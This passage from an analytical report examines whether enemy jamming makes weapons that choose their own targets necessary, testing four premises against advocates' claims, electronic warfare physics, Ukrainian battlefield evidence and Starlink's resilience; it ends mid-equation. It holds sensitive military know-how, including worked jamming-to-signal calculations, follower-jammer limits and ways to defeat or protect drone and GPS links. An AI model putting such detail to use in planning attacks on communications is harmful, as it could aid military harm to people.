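# Does Communications Denial Force Weapons to Be Autonomous?

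## The claim that jamming makes autonomous weapons necessary

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Advocates of such weapons cite their speed and the shortage of drone pilots, but one of their most persistent arguments is that an enemy can jam or cut the radio connection to a human operator on which most armed drones depend. On this view, a drone that loses its connection and cannot choose a target by itself is wasted. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a short briefing for members of the US Congress, gives the expected benefit of autonomous weapons in its first paragraph: forces could keep operating where communications are degraded or denied and older systems might fail. The argument matters more since 21 November 2026, when the 128 states at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting an international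 instrument on these weapons (The Brussels Times, *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, 2026). They left open whether any new rules would be legally binding (The News International, *'Killer robots'*, 2026).

Suppose a pilot is steering a small attack drone towards a parked truck, using video from its camera. The picture breaks up a kilometre short of the truck, and the drone stops receiving commands. At 100 kilometres an hour, it is 36 seconds from the truck.

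If a drone loses contact with its pilot while approaching a truck, what it does next depends on what people installed and set before take-off. A basic remote-controlled drone carries on until it hits the ground. One programmed with a fixed response to a lost link may climb in search of a signal, circle, or turn for home. A drone with its own means of navigation can fly on to coordinates the pilot entered, and will hit the truck if it has not moved. If the pilot marked the truck on the screen before losing the video feed, an onboard tracker can keep it in view and steer the drone into it. A drone with software that recognises vehicles can search the area and pick one, which might be the truck or the ambulance behind it. Only this last drone selects its own target. In the other cases, either a person has already chosen the truck or no attack takes place.

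### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. The denial premise: the enemy will cut the link between operator and weapon.
2. The control premise: human control of an attack needs a working link at the moment of attack.
3. The alternatives premise: a weapon that has lost its link is useless unless it can choose its own targets.
4. The cost premise: the military value lost by forbidding this is too great to accept.

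The conclusion is that armed forces must have weapons that choose targets without a human. It depends on all four premises, and different evidence would refute each.

Communications denial means enemy action that stops messages passing between a weapon and its operator, at some place and for some time. Armies do jam each other's drones, but losing contact over one village for an hour does not rule out a human decision an hour later. Degraded communications, in which a link still works slowly or intermittently, may also let an operator approve or refuse an attack. Jamming does not make autonomy necessary if links survive attack often enough, if crews can switch to a connection that jammers do not reach, or if the gaps are short enough to wait out.

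The control premise depends on what counts as human control. If an officer decides at ten o'clock that a weapon may attack tanks in a certain valley until noon, losing radio contact at half past ten does not undo that decision. If such prior authorisation counts as human control, the premise is false, and commanders do not have to choose between controlling a weapon and using it under jamming. Opponents of autonomous weapons can then argue that human decisions made in advance are enough and machines need not choose targets, while supporters can argue that a machine choosing targets within limits set in advance was under human control all along.

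The alternatives premise, as it stands, is false if even one kind of weapon is useful without a link or the ability to choose its targets. The drone that steers into the truck its pilot marked seems to be such a weapon. An advocate can still make a narrower claim about targets that nobody had found before the link was lost, such as a missile launcher that moves every few minutes. How many such targets there are, and how much they matter, then bears on the cost premise.

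The claim assumes that the military value lost by forgoing autonomous weapons outweighs the harm of their mistaken attacks. Evidence can greatly strengthen or weaken this assumption but cannot settle it alone, because weighing military value against harm is partly a value judgment. The loss is small if other weapons can reach most of the same targets, if a drone costs so little that the crew can send another, or if machines choose targets so badly that permission to use them adds little military value.

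### Links, satellites and loops

A datalink connects the operator to the weapon, carrying commands out and video or other data back. Jamming floods a receiver with interference so that it cannot pick out the wanted signal. The drone has one receiver for commands and the pilot has another for video, so the drone can keep sending video after commands stop reaching it, or keep responding to commands after the pilot loses the video.

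Satellite navigation is a separate system. The drone computes its position from timing signals sent by GPS or similar satellites, without exchanging messages with the operator. An enemy can also jam these signals, or spoof them by sending the drone's receiver false signals that make it compute the wrong position. A drone may therefore lose either its link to the operator or its satellite navigation while the other still works.

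Specialists also classify weapons by the human's place in a "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. The Congressional Research Service matches these classes to the categories in the US directive on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A weapon with a human in the loop attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, and the directive classes it as semi-autonomous. A weapon with a human on the loop selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it, and the directive classes it as a supervised autonomous weapon. A weapon with the human out of the loop selects and attacks targets without that supervision. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) observes that the distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous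 depends on who judges the target, and that a very sophisticated machine can be semi-autonomous.

A human on the loop needs a live connection to supervise the weapon throughout the attack. If jamming cuts the link, the weapon continues unsupervised unless it is programmed to stop. A human in the loop needs the connection only until they have picked the target. If the weapon can finish the flight alone, the arrangement with more human control can therefore be less vulnerable to jamming.

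### What "autonomy" covers

A drone that has to finish its flight alone may need to navigate without satellites. It can compare the ground below with a stored map, or add up its own movements from its last known position. These methods determine only the drone's position, not what it attacks, and an unarmed survey drone could carry the same equipment.

Terminal homing is onboard steering to a target that a human has already chosen, usually in the last part of the flight. The Switchblade 600 is an American drone that circles before it dives on its target. According to Just Security, operators piloted early versions up to the final dive, but the drones could pursue a selected target after losing their data connection. The Department of Defense counts this kind of guidance as semi-autonomous if an operator still decides what to attack.

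Target selection is the decision to attack a particular object or person and no other. It is usually easy to distinguish from homing, but some cases are unclear. Under the US directive, choosing a specific group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, counts as selecting a target, but choosing a general class, such as a model of tank, does not. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, a person has chosen the formation, but software is choosing the tanks, some of which may never have belonged to it.

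People use "autonomy" for all of these abilities, often in one sentence. DARPA (2016), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, quoted its programme manager Jean-Charles Ledé on about 20 "autonomous behaviors" for places where the enemy had compromised both communications and navigation. When the agency later tested the resulting software, C4ISRNET's *These drone swarms survived without GPS* (2018) mentioned GPS in its headline and opened with enemy jamming and a human who monitors the swarm without micromanaging it. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS, a Washington think tank, gives the loss of the operator's link as the reason for a machine to plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find and identify the target, and choose how to strike it. But a drone without GPS needs only another way to find its position, which has no bearing on who should choose the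 target.

An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, objects that much of what companies market as autonomous is remote control with extra features. It then cites electronic warfare and GPS jamming as reasons why autonomy is crucial, again treating them as one kind of interference. When a drone flies through jamming and hits the truck that its pilot marked, the result counts against the alternatives premise. Confusing the two kinds of interference makes it look like a success for autonomy, and so like support for weapons that choose their own targets.

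Frontline accounts suggest that most of the autonomy in use in Ukraine is limited. In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, Bondar says that people at the front describe real killer robots as still far off, and that the autonomy deployed there consists of separate functions such as navigation and automatic target recognition. In The Cipher Brief's *The global race to produce AI driven war machines*, the defence analyst Stacie Pettyjohn likewise speaks of "narrowly bounded autonomy". Target recognition comes close to making a weapon autonomous, since software that can identify a tank needs only permission and control of the trigger to attack it.

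### Who has made the argument

The first US directive on autonomy in weapons, issued in November 2012, listed communications degradation among the causes of failures that could lead to unintended attacks, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted at the time. Within a few years, Pentagon researchers were proposing more autonomy as the solution to degraded communications.

DARPA's *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015) announced Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment, or CODE, a programme to develop software that would let one person command six or more drones. Ledé compared the drones to wolves that "hunt in coordinated packs with minimal communication". The drones would recommend actions, and a human supervisor would approve them, reject them or ask for more data. Ledé's stated aim was to rely less on high-bandwidth links, a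 more modest goal than operating without any links.

Three years later the emphasis had moved. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of trials in Arizona in which up to six real drones and 24 simulated ones stood in for strike aircraft. A human commander set the mission objectives. The testers then denied the drones communications and GPS for extended periods, and the drones carried on "without live human direction", engaging pre-planned targets and "pop-up" ones behind a simulated air defence. A person had presumably chosen the pre-planned targets, but only the software could have chosen targets that appeared after contact ended. The trial showed that machines could do this in a partly simulated exercise, but not that a commander would have had no other option.

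Alexander Kott, chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, told C4ISRNET reporter Kelsey Atherton in 2018 that future battlefields would bring congestion and "active and probably effective interference by the adversary". Kott concluded only that remote operation "is a challenge". Atherton went further and wrote that remotely operated machines would have to operate on their own, with minimal human control, to take part in future wars.

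In July 2022, Caitlin Lee of the Mitchell Institute, an American air power think tank, ran a workshop at which 40 government and industry experts gamed drone missions in a war over Taiwan. That December, in the Breaking Defense interview *For UAS to operate in contested airspace, autonomy is key*, she said that the existence of a datalink is itself a vulnerability. A force can make the link robust and keep responding to enemy countermeasures, or it can let the machine decide. Lee thought it operationally better to have no human in the loop, if the force could minimise or eliminate harm to civilians and its own troops. *Bring on the unstoppable rise of thinking war machines* (Swope, 2024) similarly argues that the war in Ukraine has shown battlefield communications to be fragile and easily disrupted, leaving drones unable to receive orders.

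By 2026 the claim had become more absolute. Bondar and Mande call the link "the tether" and write that most unmanned systems become scrap once they lose it, which states the alternatives premise without qualification. A few lines later they report that navigation assistance and target recognition are already routine in Ukraine, so some drones evidently remain partly useful without the link. Ukrainian developers describe going further. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* quotes the drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy as saying of one group of attack drones that there was "no connection to the drone at all". CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by contrast, describes fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration in Ukraine and human oversight as still critical in decisions to attack.

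QOSHE's *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), a repost of a *Foreign Affairs* essay by the retired US general David Petraeus and his co-author Flanagan, is the fullest recent statement of the argument. Petraeus and Flanagan write, "No commander can count on continuous human control." They report that Ukrainian crews routinely launch drones knowing that the enemy will jam or spoof the control links within minutes, and that success depends on the software that then takes over. From this they predict that whole formations will keep up an offensive while jamming cuts links across entire sectors, and that an army that insists on human control of the tempo will be at a serious disadvantage.

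Under Petraeus and Flanagan's proposal, commanders would set the area, the time limit, the permitted targets and the conditions for breaking off, and would recall or redirect the formation whenever they could reach it. Their example is an order to strike armoured vehicles moving in a defined corridor, but to get human confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. This is a stronger case than simply claiming that jamming leaves no choice, but it gives up part of that claim. Preset limits are a form of prior authorisation, so the argument no longer depends much on the control premise. A drone that needs confirmation to fire near a hospital also cannot fire there once its link is down, so Petraeus and Flanagan accept losing the attack in those places.

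The United States, which has taken part in the UN talks since 2014 and does not support a ban, has also made an argument there that does not depend on communications being jammed. In a March 2018 paper on the humanitarian benefits of autonomous weapons, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, it argued that automated target selection and engagement can strike military targets more accurately and with less risk to civilians.

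### Early objections

Several of the objections came from people who accepted much of the case. In Atherton's 2018 article, Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, questioned the premise that communications would be denied. CODE's technical specification told developers to assume no more than 50 kilobits per second back to a human commander, about the speed of a 1990s telephone modem. Scharre estimated that this could carry a snapshot of a military object perhaps every other second. That allows 100 kilobits, or about 12 kilobytes, per picture, enough for a small, coarse photograph that a person might still be able to judge. Although CODE's name includes "denied environment", the programme had been planning for degraded communications. This point is limited, because the later trials covered a complete loss of communications.

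Petraeus and Flanagan raise another problem for the same premise. In December 2024, a Ukrainian National Guard brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only unmanned ground vehicles and drones, all under remote control. They credit careful planning and disciplined communications for the brigade losing no machines to Russian jamming. One assault proves little about a whole front, but it shows that a crew can prepare for jamming and keep its links.

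US policy conflicts with the control premise. The Congressional Research Service explains that the "human judgment" the directive requires covers broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not mean manual control of it. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is an illusion because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the AI's speed and authority. If he is right, a working link does not guarantee control.

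Despite her enthusiasm, Lee challenged the cost premise, telling Breaking Defense that some drones may be so cheap that losing one to jamming is fine. She added that autonomy "is not a workaround", because drones that cooperate must still communicate with each other and people must still learn at some point how an attack went.

Ukraine's defence ministry has not adopted the conclusion either. UNITED24 Media reported in August 2026 that the ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a human to verify the target in the final stages of an interception. It added in the same article, however, that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons.

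## How radio links are jammed and protected

The textbook *EW 102* stresses that jamming affects the receiver of a radio signal, not the transmitter. Jamming must therefore reach the drone to stop commands, but to stop the video it must reach the operator's antenna, which may be kilometres behind the front.

Jamming a drone's command, video and satellite navigation signals at once takes coordination. In *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations* (2025), Jack Watling and Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, describe how it might work. The unit beneath the drone would jam its command frequencies, a neighbouring unit would jam its satellite navigation, and a longer-range jammer would attack the video receiver. They expect this would usually work only briefly, perhaps long enough to bring up an interceptor or hide equipment.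 A drone controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable has no radio link to jam.

### The jamming equation

Engineers compare the two signals with the jamming-to-signal ratio, J/S, which is the power of the jamming at the receiver divided by the power of the wanted signal there. In free space, with no ground or obstacles to block or reflect the waves, the ratio is:

J/S = (Pj·Gj / Ps·Gs) × (ds/dj)²

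- Pj and Ps are the transmitting powers of the jammer and of the sender.
- Gj and Gs are the gains of their antennas, meaning how strongly each antenna concentrates its power towards the receiver.
- dj is the distance from the jammer to the receiver, and ds the distance from the sender to the receiver.

The distances are squared because radio power spreads over the surface of an expanding sphere. The version of the formula in RF Essentials' *How do I calculate the effective radiated power required*, an engineering reference page, also includes the receiving antenna's gain towards the jammer and towards the sender. These two gains cancel if the antenna receives equally well from every direction.

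Engineers usually express the jamming-to-signal ratio in decibels. Zero decibels means equal power, 10 means the jamming is ten times as strong as the signal, and 20 means a hundred times. A link generally fails when the ratio is well above zero and survives when it is well below, though the exact threshold depends on the radio.

If a drone is 10 kilometres from a 1-watt controller and 2 kilometres from a 10-watt jammer, with equal antenna gains, the jammer has ten times the power and is five times closer. Its signal at the drone is therefore 10 × 5² = 250 times (24 decibels) stronger than the controller's, and the commands do not get through.

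The operator can protect the link in two ways. Spreading the signal over 100 times as much bandwidth gains 20 decibels. A directional antenna on the drone, about 30 times more sensitive towards the operator than towards the jammer, gains another 15. Together they reduce the jammer's advantage from 24 decibels to minus 11, and the link holds. But if the jammer is only half a kilometre from the drone, its advantage before protection is 36 decibels. The same measures reduce that to 1 decibel, which leaves the link close to failure.

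| Distance from jammer to drone | Unprotected link | Protected link |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 16 dB | −19 dB |
| 2 km | 24 dB | −11 dB |
| 0.5 km | 36 dB | 1 dB |

To match the protected signal from 2 kilometres away, the jammer would need about 126 watts instead of 10.

### Why jamming is worst near the target

Defenders often put jammers beside whatever they want to protect, so an attacking drone flies towards the interference and away from its operator. Suppose the 10-watt jammer is parked next to the truck, 10 kilometres from the operator. By the same equation, an unprotected drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour loses its commands after 2.4 kilometres, about four and a half minutes before it would reach the truck. At the same speed, the protected drone receives commands until it is about 530 metres from the truck, 19 seconds before impact.

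The enemy cuts the link in both cases, so both seem to confirm the denial premise, but the protected drone only has to steer itself after the cut. Its operator has more than nine kilometres of flight before then to find the truck and decide to attack it.

A jammer beside the truck is less effective against the video, because the jammer and the approaching drone are both about 10 kilometres from the operator's antenna. If the drone transmits at 1 watt, the jammer's advantage at that antenna is only 10 decibels. A directional antenna does little to reduce this advantage, because when it points at the drone it also points at the jammer behind it. A hill between the two sides may help more, by blocking a jammer on the ground while leaving the drone in view.

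Drone radios mostly need a clear line of sight, so terrain can protect a link or break it. The textbook *Tactical Electronic Warfare* advises moving transmitters down from hilltops to places where friendly receivers can still pick them up but a ridge shields them from the enemy. A low-flying drone can use a ridge in the same way. But flying low may also put trees or buildings between the drone and its operator, so the video can break up in the final dive even without jamming.

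Signals also weaken faster with distance near the ground, because waves reflected from the surface partly cancel the direct ones. *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (2022), an article in the electronic warfare journal JED, uses a standard formula for flat ground in which received power falls with the fourth power of distance and rises with the square of each antenna's height. A drone that descends from 100 metres to 10 loses 99 per cent of its controller's signal if the path between them is long enough for this formula to apply. The free-space equation is still more accurate at distances of a few hundred metres, so the drone loses much less of a nearby jammer's signal.

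JED works through an example in which two ground radios are 3 kilometres apart and a jammer is 4 kilometres from the receiving radio. The jammer radiates about 8 watts and the transmitting radio about 5, and the jamming arrives 3 decibels stronger than the message. If the radios move to within 2.5 kilometres of each other, the message is at least as strong as the jamming, which engineers call burn-through. That distance falls to 1.9 kilometres if the jammer moves a kilometre closer, and rises to 3.1 kilometres if it moves a kilometre further away, in which case the radios can communicate from their original positions. JED warns that a jamming crew may report success while the link is still working, because it knows its own signal strength but not how close together the enemy's radios are.

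Armies also have reasons to limit their own jamming. Watling and Sylvia point out that jammers are often closer to friendly receivers than to the enemy's and can easily shut down their own side's networks. In Ukraine, commanders on both sides want to stop enemy drones but still receive video from their own. Both sides therefore tend to reduce jamming for certain periods, and they fly their drones on frequencies so close together that neither can jam the other without disrupting its own video.

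Electronic warfare equipment in Ukraine has spread down to individual companies, units of perhaps a hundred soldiers. A drone may encounter many small jammers during a flight instead of a single large one at the end. Its link may fail and recover several times, and the last failure may come well before the drone reaches its target.

Complete denial is hard to achieve even in exercises. Breaking Defense's *'California jammin'* (2026) reports that officers playing the enemy in US Army wargames acknowledged that it "remains elusive", although they had jammers ranging from backpack sets to copies of powerful Russian systems. Units could switch to backup radios, but then lost their shared digital map and had to rely on poor voice calls. These networks were for commanding troops, and a drone pilot could do little with a poor voice channel. The exercises are therefore better evidence about giving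 orders before an attack than about steering a weapon during one.

### Hopping, spreading and aiming

A frequency-hopping radio changes channel many times a second, in an order that the sender and receiver know and the enemy cannot predict. A jammer that cannot follow the hops has to divide its power among the channels. Army radios commonly hop across the band from 30 to 88 megahertz, which holds 2,320 channels of the usual width. Jamming them all at once would cut the jammer's power in each channel by about 34 decibels.

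A jammer can disrupt a radio link without blocking the whole transmission. *Tactical Electronic Warfare* estimates that speech becomes unusable once interference destroys about a third of the transmission, and that data can suffer after much smaller losses. Drone commands and digital video are data. Radios can compensate by repeating messages or adding error-correcting codes, which are extra bits that let the receiver reconstruct damaged ones, but both methods use capacity that could carry new information.

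A "follower" jammer instead detects each hop and jams that channel before the radio leaves it. The jamming arrives late because the signal has to reach the jammer before the interference can travel to the receiver. By the textbook's calculation, jamming still works at 100 hops a second when this detour is almost 1,000 kilometres longer than the direct path. At 10,000 hops a second, the detour can be at most 10 kilometres longer, so only a jammer close to the link can keep up.

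Spread spectrum techniques, including frequency hopping, use more bandwidth than the message needs. In direct sequence spread spectrum, the transmitter replaces each bit with a longer code. In the textbook's simplest example, it sends 010 for every 0 and 101 for every 1. If interference changes one of the three symbols, the receiver picks the closer code and still recovers the bit. Military radios use much longer codes and keep changing them. When the receiver applies the code, it gathers the wanted signal back into a narrow band and spreads out any interference that lacks the code. The resulting gain equals the spread bandwidth divided by the original bandwidth.

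The 20 decibels in the worked example therefore require either a hundred times the bandwidth or, in the same bandwidth, a hundredth of the data. With a hundred times the bandwidth, a command link that fits into a 25-kilohertz channel would need 2.5 megahertz, which may be available. A video link 5 megahertz wide would need 500 megahertz, about twice the band used by Link 16, the main NATO datalink for fighter aircraft. Commands are thus much easier to protect than live video.

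Crowding reduces the benefit of spreading, which matters on a front where hundreds of drones may be flying at once. With 100-fold spreading, up to 100 transmitters can in principle share a band, each with its own code. Once they fill it, jamming them all takes no more power than jamming 100 ordinary signals on separate channels. The only remaining advantage is that the jammer can't concentrate its power on the most important signal.

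Link 16 combines several of these methods. It hops among 51 frequencies up to 77,000 times a second and uses direct-sequence coding and error correction. Each pulse lasts 6.4 millionths of a second, so a follower jammer is too late if the path from transmitter to jammer to receiver is 2 kilometres longer than the direct one. After error correction, the link carries between 30 and 119 kilobits per second. DARPA's CODE programme assumed 50 kilobits per second, which is within that range and is enough for snapshots but far too little for live video.

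Antennas can protect a link without using more bandwidth. A directional antenna receives well from the sender's direction and poorly from others. The textbook gives a typical gain of about 10 decibels for the antennas on military relay links, whose two ends stay still while in use. On a manoeuvring drone, a motor or electronics must keep the antenna pointed at the operator. A null-steering antenna combines signals from several elements so that signals from the jammer's direction cancel out. A four-element array can cancel at most three jammers in different directions. It needs a receiver channel for each element and a processor to combine the channels. It cannot separate a jammer from an operator in the same direction.

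These drawbacks matter more for some weapons than for others. Hopping and direct-sequence coding add little weight, since a modern software-defined radio does much of the signal processing in its processor, though fast hopping and wide bandwidth require better components. Steered antennas add hardware, weight and power consumption. A large reusable aircraft can carry them easily, but on a small drone built to crash into a truck they may leave less room for explosive or battery, and they raise the price of every attack. The link in the example could survive to within 530 metres, but a force buying drones by the hundred thousand may decide not to pay for that protection.

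The equation also assumes a jammer that only transmits noise. Watling and Sylvia describe a group of four software-defined radios in which three track a hopping signal while the fourth jams it and adjusts as the signal changes. They also describe attacks that need much less power because they exploit how a particular receiver responds to certain signals. Many radios, for instance, begin each message with a short sequence that synchronises the receiver, and jamming this sequence can make the rest unreadable. Such attacks require detailed knowledge of the enemy's equipment, which a software update can make out of date. In *Airborne Electromagnetic Warfare in NATO* (2025), Justin Bronk of RUSI reports that specialists attached to low-level Ukrainian units regularly reprogram drones and have broadly kept pace with Russian changes. A protected link may therefore stop working as the enemy adapts.

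### Links that are hard to detect

Jamming is more effective when the crew knows which frequencies to attack, when, and in which direction. A low-probability-of-intercept datalink is a radio link built to be hard to detect, usually by using narrow beams, low power and a signal spread over many frequencies. Spreading a signal over 100 times the bandwidth cuts its power at any one frequency to a hundredth, which can bring it below the background noise. A receiver that has the code used to spread the signal can still recover the message. An enemy without the code may at best notice a slight rise in power across a wide band.

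The F-35 fighter uses such a link, the Multifunction Advanced Data Link (MADL), to communicate with other F-35s. According to Shephard Media's *MADL becomes a universal translator*, it works at 12 to 18 gigahertz and sends narrow beams towards the receiving aircraft, which makes them hard to intercept. High frequencies help because a beam's width depends on the ratio of the wavelength to the antenna's size. The wavelength is 2 centimetres at 15 gigahertz and about 28 centimetres in the Link 16 band, so an antenna at 15 gigahertz can form an equally narrow beam at about a fourteenth of the size.

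Staff at Northrop Grumman, which makes MADL, explain in SLDinfo's *Crafting 21st Century Integrated Air-Enabled Combat Capability* that it grew out of the datalinks for the older F-22 fighter. The F-22's link connects it with other F-22s and is also designed to be hard to detect and intercept. Link 16 resists jamming, but it shares information with a whole network at once, so it cannot confine each message to one narrow beam.

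These fighter links suggest that aircraft can exchange information near an enemy without becoming easy to find, but they do not show that a small attack drone could do the same. Fighters can carry precise antennas, track each other's positions, and often fly high enough for a clear line of sight. A small drone descending behind a tree line has none of these advantages.

There is little public evidence on how such links perform under attack. Much has been learned from the war in Ukraine about small drones and GPS-guided weapons, but F-35s have not fought in it. US F-35s did patrol NATO's eastern border after the 2022 invasion, and Bronk reports that they sometimes failed to identify Russian air-defence radars operating in modes that NATO had not previously recorded. Those failures resulted from limits in the aircraft's sensors and libraries of known signals, and are not direct evidence of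 whether Russia could detect or jam MADL.

F-35s fought in the Middle East in 2026. Ceder reports senior officers' praise for the aircraft in *F-35 proved combat readiness during Middle East deployments, Air Force officials say* (2026), but it could have performed well without anyone jamming its datalink. International Business Times' *Iran's Space Capabilities Are Growing* (2026) covers a Pentagon report on Iran's expanding electronic warfare capabilities, including GPS jamming, and mentions that US forces faced jamming in the Strait of Hormuz. GPS jamming is not evidence that Iran cut links between fighters. Trevithick describes in *New Details On How Space Force Has Waged Electronic Warfare Against Iran* (2026) how the US Space Force also waged electronic warfare against Iran, so Iran's jammers did not operate unopposed.

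A lack of public information about fighter links is hard to interpret, because an air force would have reason to hide both a link's failure and how well it resisted a particular jammer. Bronk removed classified details from his study and could not quote or attribute much of his research.

Iran also struck satellite communications equipment and radars at US bases in Bahrain, Qatar, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026). No radio technique protects against such strikes. Destroying a ground station can cut every link that runs through it, including links to aircraft far from any jammer. The defence is to have spare terminals and alternative routes.

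### The jammer as a target

In a working paper for the Australian Army's Land Warfare Studies Centre, Frater and Ryan note that jammers, like radios, emit radiation that an opponent can exploit. The opponent can locate a jammer by using a direction finder to measure the bearing of its signal from two or more places, and the bearings cross near the jammer.

More power makes the jammer easier to find. Suppose a receiver can just detect the 1-watt controller from 10 kilometres away. In free space, with similar signals and antennas, it could detect the 10-watt jammer from about 32 kilometres. It could detect the 126-watt jammer needed to match the protected link from 2 kilometres at a distance of about 112 kilometres, though hills and the curvature of the Earth would usually reduce that range. Anti-jam protection therefore means the enemy must either move the jammer closer to the drone or transmit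 a signal that is easier to detect.

Finding a jammer precisely enough to hit it takes equipment and people. Watling and Sylvia report that for most of 2022 and early 2023, Ukraine lacked the specialists and equipment to run the preferred three direction-finding positions per sector. It used two instead, which made its estimates of a jammer's location less precise. Software-defined radios could also let many ordinary vehicles record the direction of a jammer's signal.

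A jamming crew can reduce the danger by transmitting briefly, switching between several jammers or placing the antenna well away from the operator and power supply, so that in the best case an enemy strike destroys only the antenna. Bronk recommends that European countries put jammers on relatively cheap uncrewed aircraft that circle over enemy territory, because jamming from a safe distance takes high power. A small jammer close to its target needs less power and is cheaper to lose.

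These methods make jamming easier to sustain, but they tend to shorten it or limit it to a smaller area. An army that wanted to block every drone frequency across a wide area for days would need many powerful transmitters, and its opponent would have days to find them. To destroy them, the opponent would also need artillery, missiles or drones within range.

### Losing navigation without losing the link

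GPS is much easier to jam than most datalinks because its signals come from so far away. A GPS satellite is about 20,000 kilometres from the receiver and transmits with an effective power of roughly 500 watts, including antenna gain. A 1-watt jammer 20 kilometres from the receiver is 1,000 times closer, so its signal arrives about 2,000 times as strong, an advantage of 33 decibels. Spreading the GPS signal recovers some of the difference, but a somewhat more powerful jammer, or a closer one, can overwhelm it.

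The best-known weapon affected was Excalibur, an American artillery shell that uses GPS to steer towards coordinates. Watling and Sylvia report that when Ukraine first used it, 70 per cent of the shells hit their targets, and most of the misses resulted from troops giving the wrong coordinates. By August 2023, Russian electronic warfare had reduced the success rate to 6 per cent.

Other figures show a similar collapse but differ on the starting rate. Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* describes research on nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023. Confirmed hits fell from 55 per cent in January to 7 per cent in July and 6 per cent in August. The starting rate may be lower because it comes from a later date or because the researchers counted only confirmed hits. A Sun Journal report, citing confidential Ukrainian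 assessments, says the success rate fell below 10 per cent before Ukraine's military abandoned the shells.

Excalibur needs no datalink after firing because no operator steers it. A person chooses the target, and the gun crew gives the shell the target's coordinates before launch. Russian jamming defeated the GPS guidance that was meant to take the shell there. Jamming also affects the navigation, rather than a link to an operator, of the Joint Direct Attack Munition, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a GPS-guided one. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* discusses leaked US documents suggesting that Russian jamming was causing some of these bombs to miss in Ukraine.

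In both cases, the jamming did not change the target a human had chosen. Inertial navigation, which adds up the weapon's own movements, can help the weapon reach the chosen place without GPS. Its errors grow over time, so it works better for short flights than long ones.

Jamming satellite navigation can also disrupt a datalink. Frequency-hopping radios must change channel at the same moment, and some take their timing from navigation satellites. Watling and Sylvia warn that jamming these satellite signals to protect a headquarters can desynchronise the headquarters' own radios. In the same way, a drone could lose both its position and its commands when the enemy jams only GPS. An accurate enough onboard clock would keep the radio synchronised until the satellite signals returned.

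## How Starlink has held up in war

A drone connected through a satellite does not need a line of sight to its operator, and its antenna points away from jammers on the ground. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, has thousands of satellites about 500 kilometres up. Ukraine's army uses it for much of its ordinary communication and to fly "mid-strike" drones, which hit supply lines, fuel stores and air defences dozens of kilometres behind the front. According to South China Morning Post's *Russia deploys powerful jammers to disrupt Starlink in war against Ukraine's drones* (2026), these drones have transformed the war. Russia therefore has a strong reason to cut the link, so Starlink is a good test of the denial premise.

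### Jamming the terminal or the satellite

A Starlink link has a receiver at each end. The terminal on the drone receives the operator's commands from the satellite, and the satellite receives the drone's video from the terminal. An enemy can try to jam either receiver, but needs different equipment for each.

A Starlink terminal receives a stronger signal than a GPS receiver does because its satellites are closer. A satellite 500 kilometres away delivers 1,600 times (32 decibels) as much power as an equally powerful one at 20,000 kilometres, the distance of a GPS satellite. Starlink uses up much of this advantage carrying video, which takes far more data than timing signals do. The terminal's antenna gives it better protection against jamming. It is a phased array, a flat panel of small elements that forms a narrow beam and steers it electronically. The terminal points this beam at a satellite,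 follows it across the sky for a few minutes and then switches to another.

In Euromaidan Press' *How Starlink made Russia's drones deadlier*, an American engineer serving with Ukraine's Azov International Battalion explains that Starlink's beam goes up while most jamming travels horizontally. Starlink's higher frequencies also help it avoid jamming. A Ukrainian drone engineer told the same outlet that Ukrainian forces typically operate their drones at or below 6.7 gigahertz, while Starlink works between 11 and 20. A jammer built for ordinary drone radios does not cover that range.

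Suppose a jammer 5 kilometres from the drone transmits with the same effective power as the satellite. The jammer is 100 times closer, so in free space its signal is 10,000 times as strong at the drone. If the terminal's antenna is 10,000 times (40 decibels) more sensitive towards the satellite overhead than towards a jammer near the horizon, the two signals are equally strong in the receiver. Within a kilometre of the jammer, the interference is at least 25 times (14 decibels) stronger than the satellite's signal, and the terminal probably loses the signal. Ground jammers can therefore cut off Starlink terminals nearby. An army would need airborne jammers to interfere from above, where the terminal's antenna is most sensitive. Chinese researchers have modelled this approach for Taiwan.

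Jamming the satellite means pointing a transmitter at the sky. The jammer and the drone are then about equally far from the receiver, so the distances in the jamming equation cancel out:

J/S ≈ (Pj·Gj / Ps·Gs) × (Grj / Grs)

- Pj, Gj, Ps and Gs are the powers and antenna gains of the jammer and of the drone's terminal, as before.
- Grj and Grs are the gains of the satellite's own antenna towards the jammer and towards the terminal.

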